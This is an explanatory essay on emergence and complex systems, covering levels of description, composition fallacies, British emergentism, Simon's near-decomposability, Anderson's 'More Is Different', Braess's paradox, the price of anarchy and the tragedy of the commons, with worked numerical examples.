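# Complex systems and emergence: how behaviour that is beneficial at one scale can be harmful at another

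## Parts, wholes and levels of description

A complex system has many parts, and its behaviour depends on how they affect one another as well as on what each part is like. Ant colonies, cities, road traffic and stock markets are common examples. Emergence occurs when the way the parts are related gives the whole a property that none of them has. The New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) describes emergence as what the parts of a system do together that they would not do alone. An act can therefore benefit one part of a system while harming the whole. A driver who cuts into the next lane may gain a few seconds but set off a jam that delays everyone behind for much longer.

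The relations between parts can matter more than the parts themselves. Steam and ice, for example, consist of identical water molecules but behave very differently (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019, *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*). There is little agreement beyond this on what makes a system complex. Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011), in *What is a complex system?*, found no concise definition that all disciplines accept. Ladyman and Wiesner's later book, also titled *What Is a Complex System?*, instead uses a list of ten features, including many interacting components, feedback and the absence of central control, according to a summary on a University of York page. A reviewer complained that the book leaves unclear which features are required and which are optional. This matters little for the question of benefit and harm, which requires only many parts and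 some way for one part's actions to affect the others.

### One system, several descriptions

A level of description is the amount of detail someone uses to describe a system. A micro description of a tank of gas, at the level of the parts, lists the position and velocity of every molecule. A macro description, at the level of the whole, gives little more than the temperature and pressure. Both are true of the same gas, but the macro description leaves out almost all the detail about the molecules, so an enormous number of molecular arrangements share the same temperature and pressure.

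Discarding detail is worthwhile because the shorter description can still be used to make predictions. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, hold that any claim of emergence requires at least a coarser description, with fewer variables, that remains predictive. In their example, molecular dynamics has to follow each particle in a fluid separately, while fluid dynamics makes predictions from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without reference to molecules.

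How complex a system is depends on the level of detail at which it is described. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam define the complexity of a behaviour as the length of its description, C = log₂ N, where N is the number of possible behaviours. A lamp that is on or off needs one bit, and a system with eight possible behaviours needs three. They compare a human being with a gas made of the same molecules. At the finest level of detail, the gas is more complex because its molecules could be in more arrangements. At the level of ordinary human perception, the human is more complex because a few numbers are enough to describe the gas but not the human.

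Road traffic can be described at the same two levels. The micro description covers each driver's position, speed and plans, while the macro description gives average speed and density, in vehicles per kilometre of lane. *When slower is faster* (Gershenson and Helbing, 2015) reports that free-flowing traffic breaks down at about 22 vehicles per kilometre per lane when cars drive at 80 km/h, but at only about 15 when they drive at 120 km/h, because faster cars need longer gaps. A lane with 18 vehicles per kilometre therefore flows freely at 80 km/h and carries 18 × 80 = 1,440 vehicles an hour. If the drivers all try to reach 120 km/h, the lane is over its limit, and a small disturbance can start stop-and-go waves that cut the road's capacity by as much as 30 per cent. We can predict this without knowing anything about individual drivers, but we can't work out from the density who braked first,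 which might be the only question that matters to an insurer.

Averages like these work when the parts' departures from the average are largely independent, so that they cancel out. They can work even when the parts interact strongly. The molecules in a solid pull hard on one another, but Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that engineers can treat each one as if it interacted only with the average of the rest. Averaging fails when particular parts affect particular other parts, as in a forest fire or a market crash.

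Biologists often use "level" in a stronger sense, to mean a layer of nature itself, such as molecules, cells, organisms or ecosystems. Miller (2024), in a paper for the Australasian Association of Philosophy, observes that defenders of such layers disagree about what makes each one irreducible to the one below. A level of description is a choice of how finely to describe a system. That choice may vary with the question, and making it doesn't require nature itself to be layered.

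### Adding up, correlation and interaction

An aggregate effect is the total result of many acts. It can arise through simple addition, correlation or interaction, and people tend to confuse these three when they argue about collective harm.

In the simplest case, the harm to a group is the sum of the harms to its members. Suppose a car trip benefits the driver by 1 and harms each of 10,000 neighbours by 0.001. No neighbour would notice the loss, but together they lose 10. Each further trip does the same harm, whether or not anyone else is driving, so the only way to misjudge the total is to fail to add up the small losses.

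Correlation concerns whether things happen together. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam imagine 100 ladders, each with a 1 in 10 chance of falling. If the ladders are independent, about ten fall on average, and the chance that all of them fall is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If instead they fall only when a gust of wind knocks them all down, and such a gust comes one day in ten, each ladder still has a 1 in 10 chance of falling and the average is still ten, but the chance that all of them fall rises to 1 in 10. Testing the ladders one at a time would not reveal this difference. In Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's own example, the ladders are tied together, which makes any single ladder less likely to fall but creates a real chance that they all fall at once. Tying them adds more than correlation, because each ladder can now hold up its neighbour or pull it over.

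Parts interact when the effect of one part's act depends on what other parts do. Crowds at an exit are a well-studied example. In the crowd model that *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems* describes, once people want to move faster than 1.5 metres per second, trying to leave faster can make them leave more slowly. The door slows them down, they press together, and friction between their bodies forms an arch across the opening that delays everyone. An arch forms only when many people push, so the effect of one person's hurrying depends on how much the others hurry. It also depends on the width of the door. Gershenson and Helbing report, from work on evacuating aircraft, that pushing slows people down at a narrow door and speeds them up at a wide one. NECSI illustrates the general point with a key, since nobody can tell from the key alone whether it opens the door.

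A simulation can also remove an interaction to test whether an effect depends on it. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026) describes a model transport network with a slow layer of short connections and a fast layer of long ones, something like buses and a metro. Slowing the fast layer shortened travel times when each node had limited room for queues (the model used sizes of 10, 40 and 1,000). When the room was practically unlimited, or the model left out queues, slowing the fast layer made journeys longer. The shorter travel times therefore depended on congestion. This result comes from a model and does not indicate how large the effect would be in an actual city.

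Of the three, only interaction has a good claim to be called emergence, and not every interaction qualifies. In *Aggregativity*, Wimsatt (1997) analyses emergence as a failure of aggregativity, where an aggregative whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts. An emergent property depends on how the parts are organised. The neighbours' loss of 10 does not, because shuffling the trips among the drivers leaves the sum unchanged. The ladders in the wind share a cause, but this does not make them more organised. A traffic jam does depend on organisation, because the same cars at a different spacing and speed would not be a jam. Two colliding cars also interact, but their collision does not need a new level of description. The jam, unlike the collision, passes the test of Krakauer and colleagues, because a coarser description of it is still predictive.

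A looser definition would let more in. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call behaviours emergent when no one can determine them from the parts individually, and on that wording the ladders might qualify, since nobody could learn about the joint fall from one ladder. The narrower use seems better, because the remedies differ. Against a shared cause it helps to make the parts less alike or to shelter some of them, whereas an interaction calls for a change in how the parts affect one another. (Philosophers also divide emergence into weak and strong, according to whether the whole's behaviour follows from the parts at least in principle.)

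### Reversals between levels, and the stadium

A reversal between levels occurs when an act or trait is beneficial by a stated measure at one level and harmful by a stated measure at another. The measures must be stated because most loose claims of this kind leave out the measure, the beneficiary or the baseline. For example, "speed limits save time" leaves out all three. The measure has to be time for the whole journey, including jams, because a limit lengthens the time spent on an open stretch. The beneficiary is the average driver, and the baseline is the same road without a limit, at a traffic density close to the point where flow breaks down. The claim is false when the road is nearly empty, for example at three in the morning with five cars per kilometre.

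"The whole" can also mean different things. Palomar College's *Distributive Fallacy*, a teaching page on logic, explains that a statement about a group may describe a composite of interacting parts (such as an organisation), a mere collection of members, or a statistic (such as an average). A change can improve the average while leaving many members worse off.

The standard illustration is a sports crowd. The Independent Institute's *Economists Mustn’t Forget the Fallacy of Decomposition* gives the example of a fan who sees better by standing up, but if everyone stands, the view may be as obstructed as before. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on tiptoe* (1977), a review of the economist Fred Hirsch, has an older version, in which one man at the circus rises on his toes and soon the whole crowd is on tiptoe.

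Suppose that, compared with everyone sitting, a spectator who stands gains 2 and makes each of the three people behind lose 1. If one person stands, that person ends at +2 and the three behind end at −1 each, so the crowd as a whole is already down by 1. If everyone stands, a spectator in the middle of the stand gains 2 from standing but loses 3 because of the three people in front, and ends at −1.

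| Your result | The three in front sit | The three in front stand |
|---|---|---|
| You sit | 0 | −3 |
| You stand | +2 | −1 |

Standing leaves you 2 better off than sitting, whatever the people in front do. A standing crowd is therefore an equilibrium, a state in which no one gains by changing only their own choice. A spectator who sits down alone drops from −1 to −3. The front row, however, ends at +2 because nobody is ahead of it, which is another reason to specify who benefits.

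With these numbers there is no interaction in the stadium, because standing is worth 2 to you in both columns and the losses add. A reversal therefore requires an externality, economists' term for a benefit or harm that an act brings to someone other than the person who acts, but it does not require emergence. An externality alone is not enough, though. If standing gains you b and takes c from each of n people behind you, then everyone who stands ends at b − nc when all stand, and the reversal appears only when b is positive and smaller than nc. If the loss to each person behind is 0.5 instead of 1, the result is 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, so everyone is better off than when all were sitting, even though the standers still impose losses on one another. Real stands probably involve some interaction too, since getting up is worth more to a person whose view has just disappeared.

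### Composition and division

The fallacy of composition is the mistaken transfer of a property from the parts to the whole, as in reasoning that all spectators would gain from standing because one would. The fallacy of division is the mistaken transfer of a property from the whole to the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates both with a research team. The team may be poor even though every member is an excellent researcher, because the members cannot work together. An excellent team can also include essential members who do no research because their job is to support the others.

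*Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (Finocchiaro, 2014) distinguishes three errors that are all called the fallacy of composition. The first is to argue from each to all taken together (a bus burns more petrol than a car, so all buses burn more than all cars). The second is to argue from the parts of a thing to the whole, and the third is to argue from the members of a group to the group, as in the stadium example. Scholars disagree about how often people make these mistakes. Richard Whately wrote in 1826 that there was "no Fallacy more common", and economists since Keynes have tended to regard it as the worst trap in their subject, but according to at least one logic textbook, genuine examples are rare. Finocchiaro searched for examples himself and found some important historical cases, but he was unsure that they were common.

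Some properties do transfer from parts to wholes. A chair whose parts are all wooden, for example, is a wooden chair. In *The fallacies of composition and division*, van Eemeren and Grootendorst argue that a property passes between parts and whole only if it is absolute, meaning that it involves no comparison with a standard, and independent of how the parts fit together. "Green" meets both conditions, so it passes from peas to a tin of peas. "Poisonous" does not transfer because it depends on structure; sodium and chlorine are both deadly, but together they make table salt. "Small" does not transfer because it is relative, and a plate of small peas can be a large helping. Finocchiaro cautions that these conditions are at best necessary, not sufficient. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst list "good" as both relative and dependent on structure, so there is no reason to assume that what is good for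 each part must be good for the whole.

The fallacy of division is to assume that what is true of a whole must be true of its parts. A cabinet can be indecisive even when every minister is resolute, because the ministers may want different things. Similarly, a traffic jam does not prove that any particular driver drove badly.

Behaviour can also harm a part while benefiting the whole. In the standing crowd, a spectator who sits down loses 2 and gives three people 1 each, so the total rises by 1. In programmed cell death, a cell dies and the body benefits. Traffic lights are a milder example. Gershenson and Helbing describe junctions that each minimise the travel time of approaching vehicles. This works well in light or moderate traffic, but in heavy traffic the queues grow until they block neighbouring junctions. A better rule interrupts this minimisation to clear any queue that has passed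 a critical length. Drivers on the cross street then wait longer so that traffic across the city can keep moving.

In many of the cases that Gershenson and Helbing collect, the harm is milder still because the part that seems to lose is compensated. Under an adaptive timetable, bus passengers may wait longer at the stop but have a shorter door-to-door journey, because their bus no longer has to idle to keep an even distance from the next. Drivers on a cross street who wait for a longer queue to clear are not assured of a similar gain, because their overall result depends on how often they are in the longer queue themselves.

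## 1843 to 1972: do wholes have properties of their own?

### Effects that add up and effects that do not

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843), considered a body that one force pushes north while another pushes it east. After a minute, the body is as far north as the first force alone would have taken it, and as far east as the second alone would have. Mill used the name Composition of Causes for every case where the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. The sum need not resemble either separate effect. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level does not move, even though the stream and the drain each still have their full effect. A surprising total therefore does not prove that anything more than addition is going on.

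Mill's example of causes that do not add was chemistry. Hydrogen and oxygen combine into water, which shows no trace of the properties of either gas. An engineer could calculate the effect of a new combination of forces, but a chemist had to find the effect of a new combination of substances by experiment. Mill called laws "heteropathic" if they begin to operate only when the parts combine. He regarded them as the exception, since even a compound still obeys many of the old laws. For instance, water weighs as much as the hydrogen and oxygen that formed it. He also noticed that a cause can stop being additive as it grows. Some heat makes a body expand, twice as much may melt it, and three times as much may decompose it.

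It is less clear whether he thought the gap between parts and whole was permanent. He wrote that no one would ever deduce the laws of life from the laws of the ingredients alone, but he hoped chemists would find rules connecting a compound's properties with those of its elements, which would make chemistry a deductive science.

The critic and philosopher George Henry Lewes introduced the word "emergent" in *Resultants and Emergents* (1875). A resultant, such as a planet's orbit, is an effect that we can trace back to its components. An emergent is an effect in which we cannot trace how each component contributed, and his example was again water. Lewes thought that a mathematical formula might one day describe how hydrogen and oxygen turn into water, and that water would then no longer be an emergent. Defined this way, emergence depends partly on what people know, so fewer effects should count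 as emergent as science advances.

In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) first set out the purest form of the view he opposed. Pure Mechanism holds that there is one kind of stuff, that it changes only by moving, that its particles influence one another in pairs under a single law, and that a single rule gives the behaviour of any collection from those pairs. Newtonian gravity comes close, because the pull of a thousand stars on a planet is the vector sum of their separate pulls. A milder mechanist claims only that a living body's behaviour follows from its structure and the laws its materials obey elsewhere. An emergentist agrees that the body contains nothing but ordinary matter but denies that its behaviour follows from that structure and those laws.

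The obstacle to deducing a whole's properties from its parts was supposed to be one of principle. According to a summary by Closer to Truth, even a "mathematical archangel" with complete knowledge of the microscopic facts could not deduce that ammonia smells acrid until someone had smelled it. After that, the law linking ammonia to its smell is as usable as any other. Lloyd Morgan made this point about carbon bisulphide in *Emergence* (1921), saying that once chemists have seen what emerges, they can predict it the next time.

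Broad made two claims and was surer of the first. He thought he had shown conclusively that the laws linking particles to sensed qualities, such as colours and smells, are irreducible. He hoped only to state the alternatives clearly for behaviour, such as the different reactions of gold and silver to nitric acid, though he thought chemistry was the most plausible case of emergence.

### What quantum mechanics refuted

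The chemical case soon weakened. In 1927 the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms form a molecule. Two electrons shared between two nuclei have less energy than they would in two separate atoms, so the atoms stay together. The only force in their calculation is the electrical one that acts between any two charges. By 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac was confident that physicists knew the laws underlying all of chemistry (quoted in Robin Hendry, *The Physicists, the Chemists and the Pragmatics of Explanation*).

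The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in an influential 1992 history that this ended British emergentism, the tradition running from Mill to Broad. He takes the emergentists to have believed in configurational forces, extra forces that appear only when matter is arranged in certain ways. If ordinary electrical forces hold molecules together, chemistry doesn't need these extra forces, and he thinks the same is true of biology. In *British Emergentism, Rise and Fall (McLaughlin)*, an extract on Systems Common Web, he writes that advances in science led to the fall, not philosophical criticism, and he considers the doctrine coherent but false.

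Hilbert and Sartenaer, in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute this history. Philosophers attacked the position from the start, and in 1926 Stephen Pepper published a dilemma for it. If an emergent property depends completely on the parts, it adds nothing to them; if it does not, the emergentist has become a dualist. Hilbert and Sartenaer think the worst defect was that emergentists never gave a convincing reason to believe them. Samuel Alexander, one of the movement's leading figures, had said that we should accept emergent qualities with "natural piety" because they admit no explanation. Hilbert and Sartenaer add that interest in emergence revived in the 1960s and 1970s, just as logical empiricism, the school most hostile to it, was declining. The timing suggests that this hostility may have helped turn philosophers against the view, but it doesn't show whether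 the view was right about chemistry, and on that question McLaughlin's argument is strong.

However, the refutation removed only the need for special chemical forces. It did not refute the claim about smells, because a calculation of ammonia's electrons still leaves out what ammonia is like to smell. It also did not give chemists a way to derive every molecule from scratch. Ethanol and dimethyl ether contain the same atoms (two carbon, six hydrogen and one oxygen), yet ethanol is a liquid at room temperature and dimethyl ether is a gas. Eric Scerri explains in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* that compounds like these have the same Hamiltonian, the expression for total energy from which a quantum calculation starts. The Hamiltonian therefore does not distinguish them. Chemists usually fix the nuclei in a particular arrangement and then calculate the electrons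 around them, and critics object that this assumes the structure it was meant to explain. The objection shows that the reduction is incomplete, but it is not evidence for a new force.

### Simon: why levels can be studied separately

By the 1960s, one could argue that a whole is more than the sum of its parts without relying on Broad's irreducible laws. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. He held that such a system is more than the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that its properties are not trivial to infer, even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. A reductionist in principle can therefore still be a holist in practice.

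Simon used near-decomposability to explain how biologists can study cells without first solving the physics of every atom in them. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts form modules, and parts interact strongly within a module but weakly between modules. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Its rooms have well-insulated walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 12 and 18 degrees, and the room next door has two at 24 and 30. After a few hours the first room is at about 15 degrees throughout and the second at about 27. After several days the whole building is at 21.

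In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the other, but in the long run the rooms affect each other through their average temperatures. The second room is affected in the same way whether the first began at 12 and 18 degrees or at 5 and 25, because both pairs average 15. Once the first few hours have passed, one thermometer per room is enough, so a scientist can ignore the level below.

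The same building shows how a test at one level can mislead. On a hot day, the people in one room run an air conditioner that vents into the room next door. Within an hour their room is cooler, and anyone who tested only that room would conclude that the air conditioner helps. But the electricity it uses also ends up as heat, and none of the heat can leave the building. Once they switch it off and the temperatures even out, every room, including theirs, is warmer than it would have been. A short test of one module cannot detect this, because the weak links between modules take days to have their effect.

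Simon found the same structure in chemistry. Breaking a typical covalent bond, the kind that holds a molecule together, takes 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole. Breaking a hydrogen bond between molecules takes about 10, and the other attractions between molecules are weaker still, so molecules can move past one another without breaking up. Similarly, people in an organisation mostly deal with colleagues in their own department. The economy fits less well because, although most industries have strong links with only a few others, consumers buy from nearly all of them. Simon therefore had to treat consumption as a special case.

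He also used a parable about two watchmakers to suggest why modules should be so common. Hora and Tempus both make watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. Each watch takes him 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small assemblies, and when he answers the telephone, he loses only the one he is working on.

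If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part added, Hora finishes an assembly of ten without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Tempus must add 1,000 parts without interruption, which has probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch, roughly double the correct figure on his own assumptions. If each step succeeds with probability q, the expected number of steps before n successes in a row is (1/qⁿ − 1)/(1 − q). This gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora (111 assemblies at 10.6 steps each), a ratio of nearly 2,000. Simon's estimate was too high because it counted five parts for every attempt by Hora. That is right for an interrupted attempt, but nine attempts in ten succeed and use ten parts.

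The error does not damage the argument, since Simon himself said that nobody should take the number seriously. His point is that complex things form far faster when the intermediate stages are stable, so we should expect most of the complex things around us to have modules. He admitted that complex systems without modules might be common too, which is harder to rule out because we might fail to notice or understand systems whose interactions we cannot fully follow.

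### Anderson: reduction without reconstruction

In *More Is Different* (1972), Philip Anderson, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, took the argument into physics, the science where reduction had worked best. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws. Some of his colleagues concluded that only the people studying those laws were doing fundamental research, and that everyone else was working out applications. Anderson replied that this conclusion also assumes that anyone who can reduce everything to simple laws can start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. He called this assumption constructionist and thought it was false. Chemistry obeys the laws of many-body physics (the physics of large numbers of interacting particles), and molecular biology obeys the laws of chemistry, but neither is merely an application of the science below it, because each needs concepts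 that nobody would have found by studying that science.

His evidence was symmetry breaking. A system is symmetrical if it looks the same from different viewpoints, and the laws governing ordinary matter, apart from some very weak effects, treat left and right alike. In quantum mechanics a stationary state, one that does not change over time, must have the same symmetry as the laws. Ammonia follows this rule, even though chemists draw it as a lopsided pyramid, with a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the top and three positively charged hydrogens at the base. The nitrogen can pass through the triangle of hydrogens, and about 30 billion times a second it does, turning the pyramid inside out. The only stationary state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its mirror image, and this mixture has no negative end.

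Anderson then considered larger objects. Phosphorus trifluoride, a similar pyramid made of heavier atoms, should also turn inside out, but nobody had observed it doing so at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never does. Living things make sugar of only one handedness, whereas a chemist who makes it from a reaction near equilibrium gets left-handed and right-handed molecules in equal numbers. In some crystals the charges line up in one direction. The opposite direction has the same energy, but a crystal left to itself would not switch in the age of the universe. The crystal therefore lacks the symmetry of the laws that govern it. Someone who knew only those laws could work out that both directions are possible, but not which one a particular crystal has.

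A second difficulty is that concepts such as shape, rigidity and the sharp change from one phase of matter to another become exact only in the limit where the number of particles goes to infinity. Three or ten particles whirling around one another do not have a definite shape. To obtain these concepts from the laws, Anderson wrote, a physicist with a computer would have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite object. Physicists instead discovered that some atomic nuclei are shaped like footballs because they knew how a large football-shaped body would rotate and vibrate, and they recognised the pattern. Even after physicists had all the laws needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, they took 30 years to explain it.

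All this better supports a claim about what people can do in practice than one about what is possible in principle. Physicists eventually explained superconductivity using known laws. Every real crystal has a finite number of atoms, so the infinite limit is an approximation, though an extremely good one. Anderson was also cautious about extending the argument to living things and societies, where he thought the only useful parallel might be the general rule that taking a system apart is easier than building it up from its parts. The practical claim has lasted well. In the review *Emergence*, the physicist McKenzie (2025) notes that even when the exact position of every atom in a solid is known, predicting whether the material will be a metal, a magnet or a superconductor remains extremely difficult.

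### Concepts and causes

By 1972 reductionists had made a good case that wholes need concepts of their own. That is enough to judge benefit and harm at different levels. To show that the air conditioner makes the building hotter, one needs a measure of how hot the whole building is and an account of how heat moves between rooms. The result is the same whether or not the building has causal powers beyond those of its parts.

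It was still unsettled whether wholes have causal powers of their own. McKenzie gives the example of a gas in an insulated cylinder. When someone slowly pushes in the piston, the volume shrinks and the molecules speed up on average, which looks like a change in the whole acting on the parts. But the piston is also made of atoms, and each molecule speeds up because it bounces off a surface moving towards it. If the collision account is complete, the change in volume seems to have nothing left to cause, and if it is incomplete, someone has to say what it leaves out. This is Pepper's dilemma of 1926 again, and Jaegwon Kim, Mark Bedau and David Chalmers later returned to it in different ways.

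## 1968 to 1978: sensible choices that add up to a bad result

### The presumption that private gain serves the public

By 1968, economists had long had a mostly reassuring theory of how individual choices add up. In *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), Bernard Mandeville described a hive that prospers because its bees are greedy and vain, since their luxuries give other bees work. When the bees turn honest, trade collapses. Adam Smith disliked Mandeville's praise of vice, but in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) he also argued that people who seek only their own gain often promote the public interest, as if guided by an "invisible hand". In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin granted that Smith never claimed this was always true, but thought he had encouraged others to assume it.

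Economists proved a precise version, the first welfare theorem, in the 1950s. Under this theorem, when competitive markets are in equilibrium, no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem requires that buyers and sellers each be too small to influence prices, and that they know what they are buying. Everything people care about must also have a price, which rules out externalities, the effects of one person's choices on others outside the market. The result need not be fair, since a market in which one person owns nearly everything can satisfy the theorem.

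Between 1968 and 1978, a mathematician, an ecologist and an economist each described a simple situation with an unpriced externality, in which people do not pay for the effects of their choices on others. Drivers delay other drivers, herders take grass from their neighbours' cows, and a family that moves house changes the mix of two neighbourhoods.

### Braess's paradox

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel every morning from Start to End, either through A or through B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on it. The road from A to End is wide and takes 45 minutes however many people use it. The route through B has the same kinds of road in the opposite order, taking 45 minutes from Start to B and T/100 minutes from B to End. If one route has more drivers, it is slower, and some of them switch. Traffic therefore settles at 2,000 drivers on each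 route, and each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The city then opens a shortcut from A to B that takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End uses both narrow roads and takes about 40 minutes, which saves 25. A narrow road takes only 40 minutes even with all 4,000 drivers on it, while a wide road takes 45, so every driver does best to use both narrow roads, whatever the others do. Once they all do, each journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes, 15 minutes longer than before the shortcut opened. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because either old route would now take 85 minutes.

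*Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) compares this structure to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects gains by confessing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stayed silent. The stadium was similar, but standing up there was worth the same whether or not others stood. The time a driver saves by taking the shortcut depends on how many others use it, falling from 25 minutes when nobody else does to 5 when everybody does.

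The shortcut would slightly reduce the average journey time if few people used it. With 500 drivers on it and the rest split evenly between the old routes, the average would be 64.7 minutes. But those 500 would take 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, so the others would want to switch to the shortcut.

They switch because each driver ignores the delay they cause others. A driver who joins T others on a narrow road spends about T/100 minutes there and adds a hundredth of a minute to each of the other journeys, or another T/100 minutes in total. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, call this second amount the "conscientious" term. If drivers counted it as well as their own time, traffic on roads like these would settle into the pattern with the lowest total time. When all 4,000 drivers are using the shortcut, one who returns to an old route loses 5 minutes but saves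 the others about 40 minutes in total.

A toll can make drivers take into account the delay they cause others. If the toll on each narrow road is equivalent to 22.5 minutes of a driver's time, 500 people take the shortcut and the average journey falls to 64.7 minutes. However, each driver's journey time and tolls together are then equivalent to 90 minutes, which is worse than the 80 minutes without a toll. Drivers gain only if the city gives the money back or spends it on something they value.

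The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the original example in 1968, and Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005) translated it into English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*. His new road makes journeys longer only at some levels of traffic. When the flow is 2, everyone uses the road and it shortens the journey from 61 to 52. When the flow is 6, it lengthens every journey from 83 to 92, and when the flow is 20, nobody uses it. Similarly, the shortcut in the 4,000-driver network would help if there were fewer than 3,000 drivers, does harm between 3,000 and 9,000, and goes unused above that.

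Closing every road that causes the paradox today would also be risky. *Wardrop equilibrium and Braess's paradox for varying demand* (2023) gives an example of a path that drivers need at one level of traffic, don't need at a higher level, and need again at a still higher level. In a note, *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess calls the result counterintuitive but not a real paradox, because it only shows that an equilibrium can differ from an optimum.

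### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the total travel time when drivers choose their own routes, divided by the lowest total possible. The simplest example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920 and has two roads. The first always takes an hour. The second takes x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it, so it is never slower than the first. Everyone therefore takes the second road, and every journey lasts an hour. The average time is lowest when half the drivers use each road, at ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ ¾ = 4/3.

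Roughgarden and Tardos proved that no network of any size does worse than this, as long as the travel time on each road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic. In the 4,000-driver network the ratio is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. The bound also limits Braess's paradox, so closing roads in such a network can never cut total travel time by more than a quarter.

Traffic on real roads slows abruptly near capacity. If Pigou's second road takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x, everyone still uses it and takes an hour, but the best split would average only 0.28 hours. That makes the price of anarchy about 3.5, and higher powers raise it without limit. For such roads, Roughgarden and Tardos proved the weaker result that drivers who choose their own routes spend no more time in total than twice as many drivers would spend on the best possible routes. The comparison has some practical importance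 because Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, think real city traffic is probably closer to the selfish pattern than to the best one.

### Evidence from springs and roads

The same mathematics applies to objects that make no choices. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a device by Cohen and Horowitz in which a weight hangs from two springs, one below the other, joined by a short string. Two longer strings hang slack beside them. Cutting the short string makes the weight rise, because the long strings pull tight and each spring then carries half the weight instead of all of it.

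The evidence from roads is weaker. The usual example is 42nd Street in New York, which the city's transportation commissioner closed for Earth Day in 1990. Tittel recounts in *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* that people expected terrible traffic, but congestion in the area fell. But Earth Day was a Sunday that year, and one unusual Sunday cannot show how the same drivers would have travelled with the street open. A case from Stuttgart is closer to a test. The city invested in its roads in the late 1960s, and traffic did not improve until the city closed a newly built section.

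In other cases the number of trips may have changed. Traffic in Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway, but Seoul also reorganised its buses around the same time. When a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the other bridges carried more cars, but fewer cars crossed the river in total over the next two years. Braess's argument assumes a fixed number of drivers. If some people stop driving, the remaining traffic can speed up without any paradox. Veitch Lister's *Braess's paradox and generated traffic* argues that price and demand explain such cases better.

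Nobody seems to know how common the paradox is. Steinberg and Zangwill calculated in 1983, under their own assumptions, that a randomly chosen new route was about as likely to cause it as not, whereas Tittel calls it rare in street networks. In 2008 Youn, Gastner and Jeong used a model to identify roads in Boston, New York and London whose closure should shorten journeys, but testing such a prediction requires actually closing a road. *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* (2026) works out which added links can cause the paradox on a street grid, and acknowledges that real traffic may never reach the equilibrium it assumes. The paradox is mathematically proven and plausibly occurs on some roads, but the famous closures do not show that it commonly causes congestion.

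### Hardin's commons

In 1832 the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked why the cattle on common land were "so puny and stunted" (quoted in Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*). Hardin made Lloyd's answer famous. On a pasture open to everyone, a herder who adds a cow receives all the proceeds, while all the herders share the damage from the extra grazing. Every herder therefore keeps adding cows, and Hardin concluded that this would ruin them all.

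Hardin put the herder's gain at nearly +1 and the total loss from overgrazing at −1. The group would then roughly break even, so there is a tragedy only if the total loss is larger than the gain. To see when that happens, suppose ten herders share a pasture and each cow is worth 100 minus the total number of cows. The most valuable herd is 50 cows, worth 50 × 50 = 2,500 in total, or 250 per herder if each keeps five.

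Now one herder adds a sixth cow. There are 51 cows, each worth 49, so this herder's six are worth 6 × 49 = 294, a gain of 44. The other herders' 45 cows each lose 1 in value, so those herders lose 45 between them. The whole group is worse off by 1, too little for anyone to notice. But the others can reason in the same way, and each further cow does more damage than the last.

To find where this stops, let Q be the total herd and q the number of cows one herder owns. Another cow brings its owner about 100 − Q and takes about 1 from each of the q cows the owner already has. The herder stops when the two are equal, at q = 100 − Q. With ten identical herders, Q is 10q, so q = 100/11, or about 9.1. The total is then about 91 cows worth 9.1 each, or 826 in all, which is less than a third of 2,500. (With whole cows, nine each is an equilibrium, since a tenth would leave its owner exactly where they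 were.)

The loss depends heavily on the number of herders. Two herders would keep about 67 cows worth 2,222 in all, which is 89 per cent of the best result, because each owns half the herd and so bears half the damage. A hundred herders would keep a herd worth only about 98 in all. Hardin's word "ruin" is therefore about right for a large group of herders but much too strong for two.

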